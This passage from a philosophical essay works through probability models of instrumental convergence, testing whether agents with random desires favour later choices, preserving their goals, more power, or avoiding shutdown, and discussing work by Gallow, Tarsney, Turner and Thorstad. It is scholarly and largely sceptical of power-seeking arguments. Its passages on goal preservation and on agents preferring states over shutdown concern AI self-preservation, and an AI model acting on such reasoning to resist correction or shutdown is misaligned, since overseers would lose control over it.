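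Gallow relies on this comparison in his case for desire preservation. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will lead her to choose a. Judging by her present desires, she compares one world, where she changes and gets a, with the better of two worlds where her desires stay the same. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires, and the probability is two thirds if all three values come from the same continuous distribution. The mathematics is the same when someone chooses among an AI model's answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that the best of k responses to a prompt matches or beats one further response with probability at least 1 − 1/(k + 1).

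So, under a uniform prior, having a maximum raises the probability from 50 to 66.7 per cent, and making the rival a fair coin raises it to 70.8. About four fifths of the lean comes from the choice and one fifth from the coin. Spreading the rival over more outcomes has little further effect. Against a ten-way draw, a choice of two wins 74.2 per cent of the time, and by the formula it can never win more than 75. The number of outcomes Sia can choose from makes more difference:

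| Outcomes she can choose from | Against one sure outcome | Against an even chance over as many others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 90.5% |

The percentages in the middle column hold for any continuous distribution, but those in the right column hold only for the uniform distribution. With four outcomes on each side, the maximum accounts for 30 of the 40.5 percentage points above even odds.

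A chance event does badly against a choice because it is seldom worth much more than the middle of the scale. Suppose a sure outcome is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1 to Sia. Her choice between two other outcomes beats it 19 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.9 and 99 per cent when it is worth 0.1, or 59 per cent overall. Against a rival always worth 0.5, the choice wins 75 per cent of the time. Both rivals have the same mean value, but the second is never worth 0.9, the value at which a rival is most likely to beat the choice. If Sia had only one outcome of her own, the spread would make no difference, because a single sure outcome is as likely to beat a coin flip as to lose to it.

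### Sets of lotteries

Real decision trees often contain both choice nodes and chance nodes. An option may lead to a chance event that then gives Sia a choice between two further gambles. For such trees, Tarsney lists the lotteries that an agent can bring about from each option, and he says that an option gives her more power when this range is wider. He defines "wider" in four ways.

In the simplest case, one option is more powerful than another because it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. Proposition 1 is that a random agent is then more likely to take the more powerful option, assuming she chooses between equally good options at random. She is indifferent if her favourite lottery in the smaller set is also the best in the larger set, and she prefers the larger set if it has something better. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, so a random agent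 is more likely to choose the larger one as long as some agents strictly prefer it.

To show that some utility functions favour the larger set, Tarsney takes a lottery that is in the larger set but not the smaller one. An agent can randomise between her strategies, so the smaller set includes every mixture of any two lotteries in it. A flat surface can separate such a set from any point outside it. Because expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, this surface corresponds to a utility function on which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The extra lottery remains better if the utilities change slightly, so a region of utility functions favours it. Tarsney's second assumption gives that region positive probability.

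Suppose one option lets the agent choose among a, b and c, and another lets her choose only between a and b. If the prior is continuous, c is her favourite one time in three, and she then takes the larger set. Otherwise she is indifferent and takes it half the time, so she takes it two times in three overall.

The two-world version of Later and Coin is another instance, because she could get Coin's single lottery from Later by randomising. Proposition 1 shows only that she is more likely to favour Later than Coin, whereas a continuous prior makes it certain that she favours Later. This is because Tarsney rules out indifference between all outcomes but not between a and b alone, so his priors can give a tie between those two positive probability. He also applies inclusion to survival. A dead agent has one lottery left. If she could have brought about the same lottery by staying alive and doing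 nothing, survival gives her at least as much power as death, though he admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization".

His second, stronger relation requires the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the agent could move a little in any direction from any lottery in the smaller set and stay within the larger set. By Proposition 2, a random agent then takes the larger set with probability 1. She can improve on her best lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. With three outcomes a, b and c, for instance, an even draw among all three lies in the interior of a free choice among them, but an even draw between a and b doesn't, because it gives c no chance. An agent who likes a and b equally, and c less, does no better with the free choice than with the draw between a and b.

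Tarsney acknowledges that real options rarely have either relation to each other, since most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Inclusion doesn't apply to the four-world tree because Later and Coin have no worlds in common.

### Relabelling the outcomes

His other two relations let the theorist relabel outcomes before comparing the sets. This generalises the exchange argument. If an observer has no reason to expect an agent to prefer some outcomes to others, then a set of lotteries and a relabelled copy of it are equally attractive from the observer's point of view.

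A 2021 theorem by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues anticipated this idea. As Thorstad explains it, they study agents that move between states and collect rewards there. One state "contains a copy" of another if, after some pairs of states swap labels, every pattern of visits available from the second is also available from the first. The first state then offers at least as many options as the second. In one example, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down for good. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, which contains a copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues show that at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states favour the right-hand room as the left-hand one, and at least as many favour either room as favour shutdown.

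Thorstad objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of either room, so the theorem implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting options.

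The objection applies to the figures in the table too. If two outcomes behind a choice node differ only in which sheep Sia counts first, the better one is hardly better than the other. Her choice then beats one unrelated outcome only slightly more than half the time, not two thirds. An observer who knows that those two outcomes are alike and the third is different can't use a symmetric prior, because such a prior gives every pair of outcomes the same chance of having similar values.

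Tarsney's third relation, permuted inclusion, holds when the larger set includes a relabelled copy of the smaller one. By his Proposition 3 (a different theorem from Gallow's Proposition 3), a random agent is at least as likely to take the larger set, but she need not be more likely to. His example has three outcomes. If the agent goes up, she gets a fixed lottery. If she goes down, she can choose between two:

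| Option | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If o₁ and o₂ swap labels, Up's lottery becomes Down's first lottery, so Down has a copy of Up and another lottery besides. But compared with Up's lottery, both of Down's lotteries move probability from o₁ to o₂. An agent who prefers o₁ therefore goes up, and one who prefers o₂ goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra choice attracts no more agents to Down and only gives those who were already going there a better lottery. For a later choice to attract more agents than its rival, it has to appeal to some who would otherwise choose the rival.

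Permuted interiority, the fourth relation, is meant to guarantee this. It requires a relabelled copy of the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger set. By Proposition 4, a random agent is then more likely to take the larger set. The proof extends the exchange argument. A random agent is as likely to prefer the smaller set to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and the larger set is better than the copy for every agent who isn't indifferent to everything. Some agents who slightly prefer the smaller set to the copy will therefore prefer the larger set to both, and Tarsney shows that these agents have positive probability.

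To show that Proposition 4 gives only a likelihood, Tarsney uses the appendix example of a choice between o₁ and o₂ against a fair coin over o₃ and o₄. He calls this a case of permuted interiority, but it doesn't meet his own definition of an interior. The lotteries over four outcomes fill a solid with four corners, and the choice between o₁ and o₂ makes available only the edge joining those two corners. A relabelled copy of the coin lies in the middle of that edge. An interior point would allow a small step in every direction, but even the smallest step from this point towards o₃ leaves the edge.

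A looser definition, requiring only that the copy lie between the ends of the edge, would admit the example but make Proposition 4 false. If Down's first lottery in the table above were changed to 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the relabelled copy of Up, with 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, would lie strictly between Down's two lotteries. But both of Down's lotteries would still shift probability from o₁ to o₂, so agents would still split evenly between Up and Down. Proposition 4 holds on the strict definition, which excludes the choice between o₁ and o₂.

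The conclusion about that choice is still correct, because the exchange argument proves it directly. Under Tarsney's symmetry assumption, the better of o₁ and o₂ is as likely to beat the better of o₃ and o₄ as to lose to it. The coin is worth no more than the better of its two outcomes, and under his second assumption there is a positive probability that an agent changes sides when the coin replaces a choice. The later-choice claim for four worlds therefore follows from his assumptions about desires, although it isn't an instance of any of his propositions.

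### Removing an outcome or boosting one

All four relations leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney asks whether a better measure of power could rank every pair and still predict which option a random agent is more likely to take. He proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking can do this on his assumptions. His proof uses two options that each give the agent a later choice and leave part of the result to chance.

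With three outcomes, the pair looks like this. If the agent takes *Remove*, she can rule out one outcome, and a fair coin decides between the other two. If she takes *Boost*, she can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, and the others get 1/5 each. She will naturally remove the worst outcome or boost the best. Since rescaling her utilities doesn't change her preferences, set the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at m. Then

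Remove = (1 + m) / 2

Boost = (3 + m) / 5

Remove is better exactly when m is above 1/3. Someone who is easy to please might value two outcomes at 1 and one at 0, which makes Remove worth 1 to her and Boost worth 0.8. Someone who is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and two at 0, which makes Remove worth 0.5 and Boost worth 0.6. The first mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

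The observer can't work out from Tarsney's assumptions which sort of agent to expect. He can choose a prior that satisfies all three assumptions and gives nearly all its probability to people who are easy to please, in which case almost everyone takes Remove. He can also choose one that satisfies all three and gives nearly all its probability to people who are hard to please, in which case almost everyone takes Boost. Any ranking that puts one option above the other is therefore a wrong prediction on one of these priors, and a ranking that makes them equal is wrong on both.

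Tarsney considers measuring an agent's power by the highest probability she can give to an event, averaged over all events. An event is any set of outcomes, so three outcomes make eight events, including the empty set and the set of all three. Remove lets her give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, for an average of 0.6875. Boost allows 3/5 for a single outcome and 4/5 for a pair, for an average of 0.65. Remove gives her more power by this measure, but an agent who is hard to please prefers Boost.

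With a definite prior, we can calculate how often a random agent takes Remove. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, once the best and worst are known, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between them. It lies more than a third of the way from the worst to the best with probability 2/3, so a random agent takes Remove two times in three.

That result requires exactly three outcomes. In Tarsney's general version with n outcomes, Remove leaves an even draw among n − 1 of them, while Boost gives one outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2). When n is four, removing the worst outcome raises expected utility above that of an even four-way draw by a third of the gap between the worst utility and the average, and boosting the best raises it by a third of the gap between the average and the best. A uniform prior is symmetric about its mean, so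 either gap is equally likely to be the larger, and agents split evenly between Remove and Boost. With five or more outcomes, they are more likely to choose Boost.

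## What must be true of the later choice for it to be worth having?

In the opening tree, the value of Later depends on a choice Sia has not yet made. To treat Later as worth the larger of her two values, she has to assume that at the second square she will still have her present desires, that she will choose by them, and that choosing will not itself make her worse off. She must be able to foresee this at the first square, because that is where she picks between Later and Coin. She also has to assume, though the diagram does not show it, that the probabilities in the tree stay the same whatever she is going to choose.

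### A later self with other desires

Suppose that before Sia reaches the second square, she will lose her present desires and gain unrelated ones. She can't tell which outcome her new desires will favour, so at the first square she treats Later as an even chance of picking a or b. Later is then worth (X₁ + X₂)/2 to her and Coin is worth (Y₁ + Y₂)/2, so by the exchange argument she prefers Later exactly half the time. If she knew that her new desires would favour a, Later would be worth X₁, and she would be comparing a sure outcome with a coin toss. By Gallow's Proposition 3, she would again prefer Later exactly half the time. Sia makes the first choice using her present desires, so the fact that she would later get what she then wanted gives her no reason to prefer Later.

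Most changes of desire are less drastic, and people with stable desires sometimes act against them. A single number can represent both. Let q be the probability that the later Sia picks the world that the present Sia prefers, however strong the preference. Later is then worth q times the larger of X₁ and X₂ plus (1 − q) times the smaller. That equals their average plus (2q − 1) times half the gap between them. Under a normal prior the gap is independent of the average, and with a fair coin as the rival this gives

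probability that she prefers Later = 1/2 + arctan[(2q − 1)/√2] / π

with the arctangent in radians.

| Chance that the later Sia picks what the present Sia prefers | How often the present Sia prefers Later |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.6% |
| 90% | 66.4% |
| 75% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 0% | 30.4% |

So the lean persists even when the later self is quite unreliable. If the later self chooses wrongly one time in four, more than half of the lean remains. In the last row, the later self always picks what the present self likes less, so the coin is the better option.

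Sia may also be able to decide whether her desires change. In Gallow's tree, she will choose a if she adopts new desires. If she cares only about which outcome she gets, she never strictly prefers to change. She is indifferent if she prefers a, since she gets a either way, and she keeps her current desires if she prefers b.

In the grand-world version, where she may also care about the change itself, she keeps her desires two times in three, as calculated earlier. That figure assumes she knows what the new desires would make her choose. If she didn't, changing would be an even chance between two worlds. The choice would then have the same structure as the opening tree, with keeping in place of Later and changing in place of Coin, and under a normal prior she would keep her desires 69.6 per cent of the time.

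This result covers only one decision tree, and Gallow gives an example with the opposite result. Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it replaces that desire with a desire to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right one restores the original desire. So each time she presses the button she wants to press, she loses the desire to press it.

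*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve her goals. If she abandons a goal, she becomes worse at achieving it, but from then on it isn't her goal, so she has no instrumental reason to pursue it. On this view, there is no moment at which abandoning it is irrational. The argument seems weakest against the tree just described, where changing her desires is an option at the first square and Sia evaluates it with desires she still has. It seems stronger against the assumption that she will still have those desires at the second square. If a rational agent's goals may lapse on the way, an observer who knows only that Sia is rational needs a separate reason to think she will still have them.

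### What choosing costs

Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more deliberation, and that an agent may sensibly want to choose from a short, curated list. Having more options than other people can also provoke resentment and competition.

The four-world tree already accounts for these costs. A world includes everything that happens along the way, so X₁ and X₂ reflect any tedium or pleasure Sia finds in choosing. An observer who knows nothing about her desires has no reason to expect tedium more than pleasure. Gallow makes a similar point about the costs of acquiring resources: a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so an assumption about costs is an assumption about the agent's desires.

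On the two-world tree, however, even a small penalty for choosing matters. Later beats a fair coin there by half the gap between D(a) and D(b), so Sia takes the coin if the penalty is larger than that. Agents who hardly care between a and b are the first to switch to the coin, and the observer can no longer be certain that Sia will keep the choice for herself.

### When somebody predicts the choice

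The assumption about fixed probabilities fails in an example that Gallow calls Pay for Ignorance. Sia wants only paperclips and values each one equally. At stage 2 she will choose whether to hand over one paperclip or keep it. Yesterday some predictors analysed her program to find out which she would do. If they predicted that she would hand it over, they gave her 100 paperclips in advance. They are never wrong, and she knows this.

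At stage 1 she can pay the predictors 90 paperclips. If she pays, they keep their prediction secret. If she doesn't, they tell her what it was. Because the predictions are always right, each course of action has a definite total:

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Paperclips in total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 | Pay 1 | 9 |
| Pay 90 | Pay nothing | −90 |
| Pay nothing | Pay 1 | 99 |
| Pay nothing | Pay nothing | 0 |

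What Sia does at stage 2 depends on whether she has heard the prediction. If she has, she knows whether the 100 paperclips are hers, and handing one over would only leave her with one fewer, so she keeps it. If she hasn't, she faces Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor has already done. Gallow makes Sia an evidential decision theorist, who chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she learned that she hands over the paperclip, she would also learn that she has the 100, so she hands it over.

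A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choice and takes it into account when deciding now. If she gives up nothing at stage 1, she will hear the prediction, keep her paperclip, and end up with nothing, because the predictors will have foreseen this. If she gives up the 90, she won't know the prediction, will hand over the one, and will have 9 left. So she gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, even though she can see that the third row of the table is the best, because she doesn't trust her later self to go through with it.

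A resolute chooser picks the best complete plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a different act would have higher expected utility when the time comes. She pays nothing at stage 1, hears the prediction, hands over one paperclip anyway, and expects 99. Gallow calls sophisticated choice the orthodox view and resolute choice the less orthodox one. On both views, an agent who pays nothing at either stage makes a mistake. Her mistake was at stage 1 according to the sophisticated view, because she should have paid to avoid hearing the prediction, and at stage 2 according to the resolute view, because she should have stuck to the better plan.

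A sophisticated chooser can also solve this problem by binding herself in advance. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If Sia can fix her later act in the same way, she will do what a resolute chooser does. Binding herself raises her expected total from 9 to 99 paperclips, so it is worth up to 90 paperclips to her.

She pays to escape a later option. For a sophisticated Sia, paying nothing at stage 1 is worth 0 as long as she will be able to keep the last paperclip. Without that option, paying nothing would be worth 99. The option does harm because the predictors respond to what she is going to pick. An extra branch at the second square of the opening tree can't harm her this way, because the coin doesn't respond to her later choice. In ordinary life, even imperfect prediction can make an option harmful. For example, robbers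 have a reason to threaten a shopkeeper who can open the safe, and much less reason to threaten one whose safe has a time lock.

A reader of the online draft complained that Newcomb's problem has nothing to do with instrumental convergence. Gallow replied that he was not assuming Sia would face such a problem and had used it only to explain the two kinds of chooser. He also says he could make the same points if Sia were a causal decision theorist instead of an evidentialist.

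### Can she predict her own choice?

A sophisticated chooser needs to predict what she will do. Some philosophers hold that nobody can predict her own choice while still deliberating about it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version of this thesis, that an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among, from a strong version, that she doesn't assign them any probabilities at all.

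The main arguments for the strong thesis concern betting. Philosophers often measure someone's confidence by the price at which she would buy or sell a bet. Wolfgang Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is on her own act. Suppose picking a is worth 10 to Sia and picking b is worth 7, and someone offers her a bet that she will pick b, with a net gain of 4 if she wins. Picking b is now worth 11, so she takes the bet and picks b. She would do this whether she had to pay 1 to receive 5 or 96 to receive 100. Normally, someone would take the first bet if she thought the event more than 20 per cent likely, but the second only if she thought it more than 96 per cent likely. Sia would take either, so we can't infer from her bets how likely she thinks she is to pick b.

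In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi (2007) argues from a bet that Sia will pick a, the option she prefers. She would pay any price up to the full prize for this bet, because she can make sure of winning. If betting prices measure probability, she must be certain that she will pick a. But then picking b is no longer a serious possibility for her, so the principle that she should choose the better option no longer rules anything out. To avoid this result, Levi would rather she assigned no probabilities to her current options. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation, though not incoherent.

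Rabinowicz objected that being ready to take the bet and pick a is different from being ready to take the bet on its own. If Sia had any doubt that she would pick a, she wouldn't pay close to the full prize. Levi answered that an agent who controls what she does has no room for this doubt, and that one who has it is predicting and no longer deliberating.

The thesis is still disputed. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects many of the arguments for it and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* defends a core of the thesis but traces some of the disagreement to different uses of words such as "credence" (degree of belief). According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a decision gives someone a view of her future, as a prediction does, but this view rests on her reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely.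 The paper imagines a volunteer whose actions neuroscientists control through a chip in her brain. They tell her they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she predicts that she will go.

Sia can fold back her tree whichever side is right. At the first square she is deciding between Later and Coin, and the choice between a and b is still ahead of her. Rabinowicz reports that most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the options an agent is choosing among now. He adds that in a decision with several stages, an agent may need to predict her future choices and may have to rely on her future rationality to do so.

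At the first square, she may have been certain, on good evidence, that she would pick a. On the strong thesis, she must stop assigning any probability to that choice when she reaches the second square, which is puzzling because she still remembers the evidence. Rabinowicz suggests, on behalf of the thesis, that she might keep the probability as a believer and set it aside as a chooser.

A resolute Sia has less need for a forecast, because she settles the second act as part of her plan, but she needs to be confident that she will carry the plan out.

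### The same first act in ordinary trees

If Sia maximises expected utility and her desires are stable, an observer doesn't need to know which kind of chooser she is to make predictions about an ordinary tree, although Pay for Ignorance might suggest otherwise. An ordinary tree has no predictors, and its chance nodes have fixed probabilities that don't depend on her plans. Suppose a plan includes an inferior continuation from a square she might reach. Replacing it with the best continuation raises the plan's expected utility, because the chance of reaching that square and everything on the other branches stay the same. The best plan therefore contains the best continuation from every square she might reach, and folding back selects those same continuations. Unless there is a tie, both kinds of chooser start with the same act.

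In the opening tree, a resolute Sia can plan to take Later and pick a, take Later and pick b, or take Coin. These three plans match the one-off acts of picking a, picking b and tossing the coin, so under a normal prior she starts with Later 69.6 per cent of the time, as a sophisticated Sia does.

Gallow says that the two kinds of chooser lean towards later choices for different reasons, and that there is no reason to expect them to lean equally strongly. In his example, Sia can take today's prize or wait for the prizes of later days. With thirty prizes there are thirty plans, one for each prize, and twenty-nine of them begin with waiting. If the prizes' values are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each plan is equally likely to be best, so a resolute Sia waits 29 times in 30. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other twenty-nine, and the first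 has a 1 in 30 chance of being better. She also waits 29 times in 30, because counting plans and taking a maximum are two ways to calculate the same probability.

His caution is justified when desires change. If Sia's later desires will be unrelated to her present ones, a sophisticated Sia takes Later half the time. But a resolute Sia who can keep to her plan will pick her original favourite whatever she wants by then, so she still takes Later 69.6 per cent of the time.

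The two can also differ without any change of desires if Sia doesn't maximise expected utility. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes an agent called Frieda, who has the pattern of preferences made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. She prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose one of 100 tickets will be drawn. Tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing, but if one of the other eleven comes up, she can choose between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she would plan to gamble. Once she knows one of the eleven has come up, she prefers the certain million. Frieda foresees this change of mind if she is sophisticated, and gambles as planned if she is resolute.

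The same paper reports a result by the economist Peter Hammond. Given some technical assumptions, an agent who always follows her preferences over the options still open to her, and always does what she would have planned in advance, must maximise expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether Frieda's change of mind is a fault. Teddy Seidenfeld thinks it isn't, because a better course was never open to her. Edward McClennen thinks it would be, but that she can avoid it by being resolute, without changing her preferences.

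### Russian roulette

An agent that wants a later choice may have to accept more chance to get it. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. After each round she survives, she faces the same choice again.

A simplified version has one round. The safe option leads to one sure outcome. If Sia plays, she dies with probability 1/6, and otherwise she chooses between two further outcomes. Let all four values, including the value of death, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that a uniform draw falls below a given number in this range is the number itself, so the probability that she prefers to play is simply the average value of playing. Death is worth 1/2 on average, and the better of two uniform draws is worth 2/3, so

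probability that she plays = (1/6)(1/2) + (5/6)(2/3) = 23/36

or about 63.9 per cent. If survival led to a single outcome, the figure would be exactly one half. With ten outcomes to choose from after surviving, it would be 84.1 per cent.

Sia leans towards playing because of the choice that may follow, even though the safe option leaves nothing to chance and playing, even from her own point of view, leaves a good deal to it. Gallow concludes that a bias towards acts that allow more choices is not a bias towards acts that guarantee them, and therefore not a bias towards self-preservation.

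He also says that a sophisticated Sia is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but he assumes that the resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan. On that assumption, she would play two times in three in the simplified game, since two of her three plans involve playing. Random desires don't make the plans equally likely. The safe plan is best 13/36 of the time, slightly more than a third, because the risk of death pulls the values of the other two plans towards the middle of the scale and makes them rise and fall together. If the resolute Sia's desires are random in the same way as the sophisticated one's, both play 23/36 of the time.

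In both figures, death is one more outcome that Sia may love or hate. Gallow accepts this because Sia's desires range over whole histories of the world, including those in which she dies early or never exists. An observer who knew that she valued death at 0, the bottom of the scale, would expect her to play 5/9 (about 55.6 per cent) of the time. She would still be more likely than not to play as long as the chance of death was below one in four.

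## How much depends on the way desires are drawn?

Most of the percentages so far come from drawing Sia's value for each world independently. One reader of Gallow's online draft objected that worlds share features, so an agent who likes one world will probably like others that resemble it. Another agreed and suggested using a Gaussian process instead. This is a prior under which the values at any set of worlds have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function sets how strongly the values at two worlds are correlated, usually based on how similar the worlds are. Gallow's normal sampling is the special case in which the values at different worlds are independent.

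Gallow came closest to answering this question in his reply to a third reader, who doubted that his models corresponded to reality. He said that his assumptions about rationality were standard expected utility theory, so the place to object was his way of spreading probabilities over desires. He had chosen the most natural way he could think of, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis. He added that anyone who rejected that choice should say which distribution would make sense of the claim that Sia's desires are likely to favour seeking power or resources. It is fair to ask this of the thesis's defenders, but it doesn't show that his results hold for other distributions.

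Proposition 3, the even split between two one-off acts, still holds for the Gaussian process. Gallow's proof uses independence, but the reflection argument works as long as the observer considers each whole desire function as probable as its reflection in μ. This is true of any Gaussian process with the same mean at every world, whatever the correlations.

The same condition, that the prior treats a desire function and its reflection alike, is enough to ensure that Sia prefers Later at least as often as Coin. If Later allowed her to pick only a, she would prefer it to Coin half the time, by the even split. Letting her pick b as well can only add to the cases in which she prefers Later. How much more often she prefers it depends on which worlds resemble each other.

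### Similar outcomes and similar procedures

Two of the four worlds in the opening tree can be similar in what Sia gets or in how she gets it, and these two kinds of similarity have opposite effects.

Take outcomes first. Let r be the correlation between Sia's value for an outcome when she picks it and her value for the same outcome when it comes from the coin. All other pairs of values are uncorrelated, and each value has the same bell curve with variance 1. Sia takes the coin only if its average value exceeds both of her values for picking. The coin's lead over either pick has variance 3/2 − r, and the covariance between the two leads is 1/2 − r. The formula used earlier for three acts then gives

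probability that she prefers Later = 3/4 − arcsin[(1/2 − r) / (3/2 − r)] / 2π

Now suppose instead that Sia tends to value the two results of the same procedure alike. Let c be the correlation between her values for picking a and picking b, and also between her values for getting a and getting b from the coin. The same calculation gives

probability that she prefers Later = 3/4 − arcsin[(1 + 3c) / (3 + c)] / 2π

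| Correlation | Between the same outcome picked and tossed for (r) | Between the two results of one procedure (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.9 | 86.6% | 55.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% |

When r is 1, Sia doesn't care how she reached an outcome, so this case is the same as the two-world tree and Later is never the worse choice. When c is 1, she cares only about the procedure, much like the umpire. She finds a and b equally good, so being free to pick between them is worth nothing to her, and the observer has no reason to expect her to prefer picking to tossing.

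Most people presumably care about both. Suppose Sia's value for a world is the sum of her taste for the outcome, her taste for the procedure, and something peculiar to that world, all independent of one another. If outcomes account for a share r of the variance and procedures for a share c, the two formulas combine into

probability that she prefers Later = 3/4 − arcsin[(1 + 3c − 2r) / (3 + c − 2r)] / 2π

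This is above one half whenever c is below 1, but above the original 69.6 per cent only if r is more than twice c. If outcomes and procedures each account for half of the variance, she prefers Later 64.8 per cent of the time.

The predictability claim is more fragile. Suppose Sia can pick a, pick b or toss the coin as three separate one-off acts. With independent values, each pick is best 34.8 per cent of the time and the coin 30.4 per cent. The coin's share rises with c, and once c passes 0.2, the coin is more likely to be chosen than either pick. At c = 0.5, the coin is best 37.7 per cent of the time and each pick 31.2 per cent. The two picks split the agents who prefer picking, as two similar candidates split a vote. In the opening tree, the 62.3 per cent of agents who choose one of the picks would all take Later, where they don't have to decide between a and b until afterwards.

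Correlation between outcomes makes the sure acts more likely to be best instead. At r = 0.9, the coin is best only 13.4 per cent of the time. This is well below Proposition 5's floor of 25 per cent for three acts, which holds only when the acts' expected utilities are independent.

### Rare prizes and rare disasters

Gallow's symmetry condition excludes someone who longs for one rare thing and is indifferent to the rest. To include her, suppose each world is independently worth 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Compare getting one world for sure with a fair coin flip between two others. The coin flip is strictly better if the sure world is worth 0 and at least one of the other two is worth 1, which has probability about 2p. The sure world is strictly better if it is worth 1 and the other two aren't both worth 1, which has probability about p. So the coin flip is strictly better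 about twice as often as the sure world is.

The two options are worth the same on average. The coin is ahead twice as often, but usually by only half as much, because it gives her only a half chance of getting the good world. An observer who counts choices sees which option is ahead but not by how much. With the symmetric curves, this trade-off between how often an option is ahead and how far ahead it is never arises.

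If nearly every world is worth 1 and a rare one is worth 0, the ratio reverses, because the coin has two chances of including a world worth 0. These two cases correspond to the hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents in Tarsney's Proposition 5. He also describes agents whose values cluster near 0 and near 1 in equal numbers. They mainly want an outcome from the better half and care little which one. In this model, they correspond to p = 0.5.

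The table gives exact figures for all three kinds of agent. In the last column, Sia compares choosing later between two worlds with letting a fair coin decide between two others.

| Probability that a world is worth 1 | Sure world better, against coin better | Later choice better, against coin better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9% to 17.1% | 18.8% to 15.4% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% to 37.5% | 56.3% to 18.8% |
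| 0.9 | 17.1% to 9.9% | 18.8% to 1.0% |

The remaining cases are ties. The later choice is ahead in every row, as the exchange argument guarantees for any prior that treats the four worlds alike. Its lead is narrow among agents who are hard to please. Such an agent picks whichever option includes the rare good thing, because she prefers even a half chance of it to a free choice between two worlds she doesn't care about. The later choice gains only in the uncommon cases where both options include something good.

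If we break the ties by adding small differences, all drawn from the same bell curve, Sia prefers the later choice 64.6 per cent of the time when p is 0.1 and 71.8 per cent when p is 0.9. As before, this lead is guaranteed only if she can choose among at least as many worlds as the chance event ranges over.

The predictability claim reverses. With the same small differences added, take again the menu of a sure act, a two-way gamble and a four-way gamble:

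| Prior | Sure act best | Two-way gamble best | Four-way gamble best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38.0% | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Good worlds rare (p = 0.1) | 28.1% | 32.4% | 39.5% |
| Bad worlds rare (p = 0.9) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 24.1% |

An observer who thinks Sia is hard to please should therefore expect her to choose the four-way gamble more often than any other act. If he thinks she is easy to please, he should expect her to choose the sure act, with more confidence than he would have under the normal prior.

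### How much detail goes into a world

Magnitude depends on how a modeller divides up the possibilities. Suppose one of Sia's acts is sure to bring her a prize, and another is a coin toss between two other prizes. The first act has magnitude 1 and the second about 0.71. Now suppose the modeller also records the weather on the day she gets the sure prize, and four kinds of weather are equally likely. The sure act's probability is now spread over four worlds, and its magnitude falls to 0.5, below that of the coin toss. If Sia also has a third act, and the worlds' values are still independent draws from one bell curve, the coin toss is now more likely to be best than the sure prize, even though neither act has changed.

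If the modeller records the weather for both acts, the coin's two worlds become eight and its magnitude falls to about 0.35, which restores the original ratio between the two magnitudes. How often each act is best depends only on such ratios, so extra detail doesn't change it as long as the detail divides every world into the same number of equally likely parts.

Real acts differ in how much incidental detail they involve. A prize that Sia collects outdoors depends on the weather in more ways than one she collects indoors. Gallow told a reader that an act leaves less to chance, in his sense, when it makes the sum total of history more predictable. By that standard no real act is sure, and how a coin lands is a tiny part of what remains uncertain. Whether one act has a greater magnitude than another could then depend on details that hardly any agent would care about.

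The natural reply is that Sia will value the four weather variants alike, because they differ so little. Giving that reply means abandoning independence. If her values for an act's possible results all have correlation c with one another, then

variance of EU(A) = σ² · [c + (1 − c) · Σ P_A(W)²]

This is Gallow's formula when c is 0. When c is 1, the variance is σ² however many variants there are, so the weather makes no difference. The divided sure prize keeps a wider spread than a coin toss between two unrelated prizes only if c is above 1/3.

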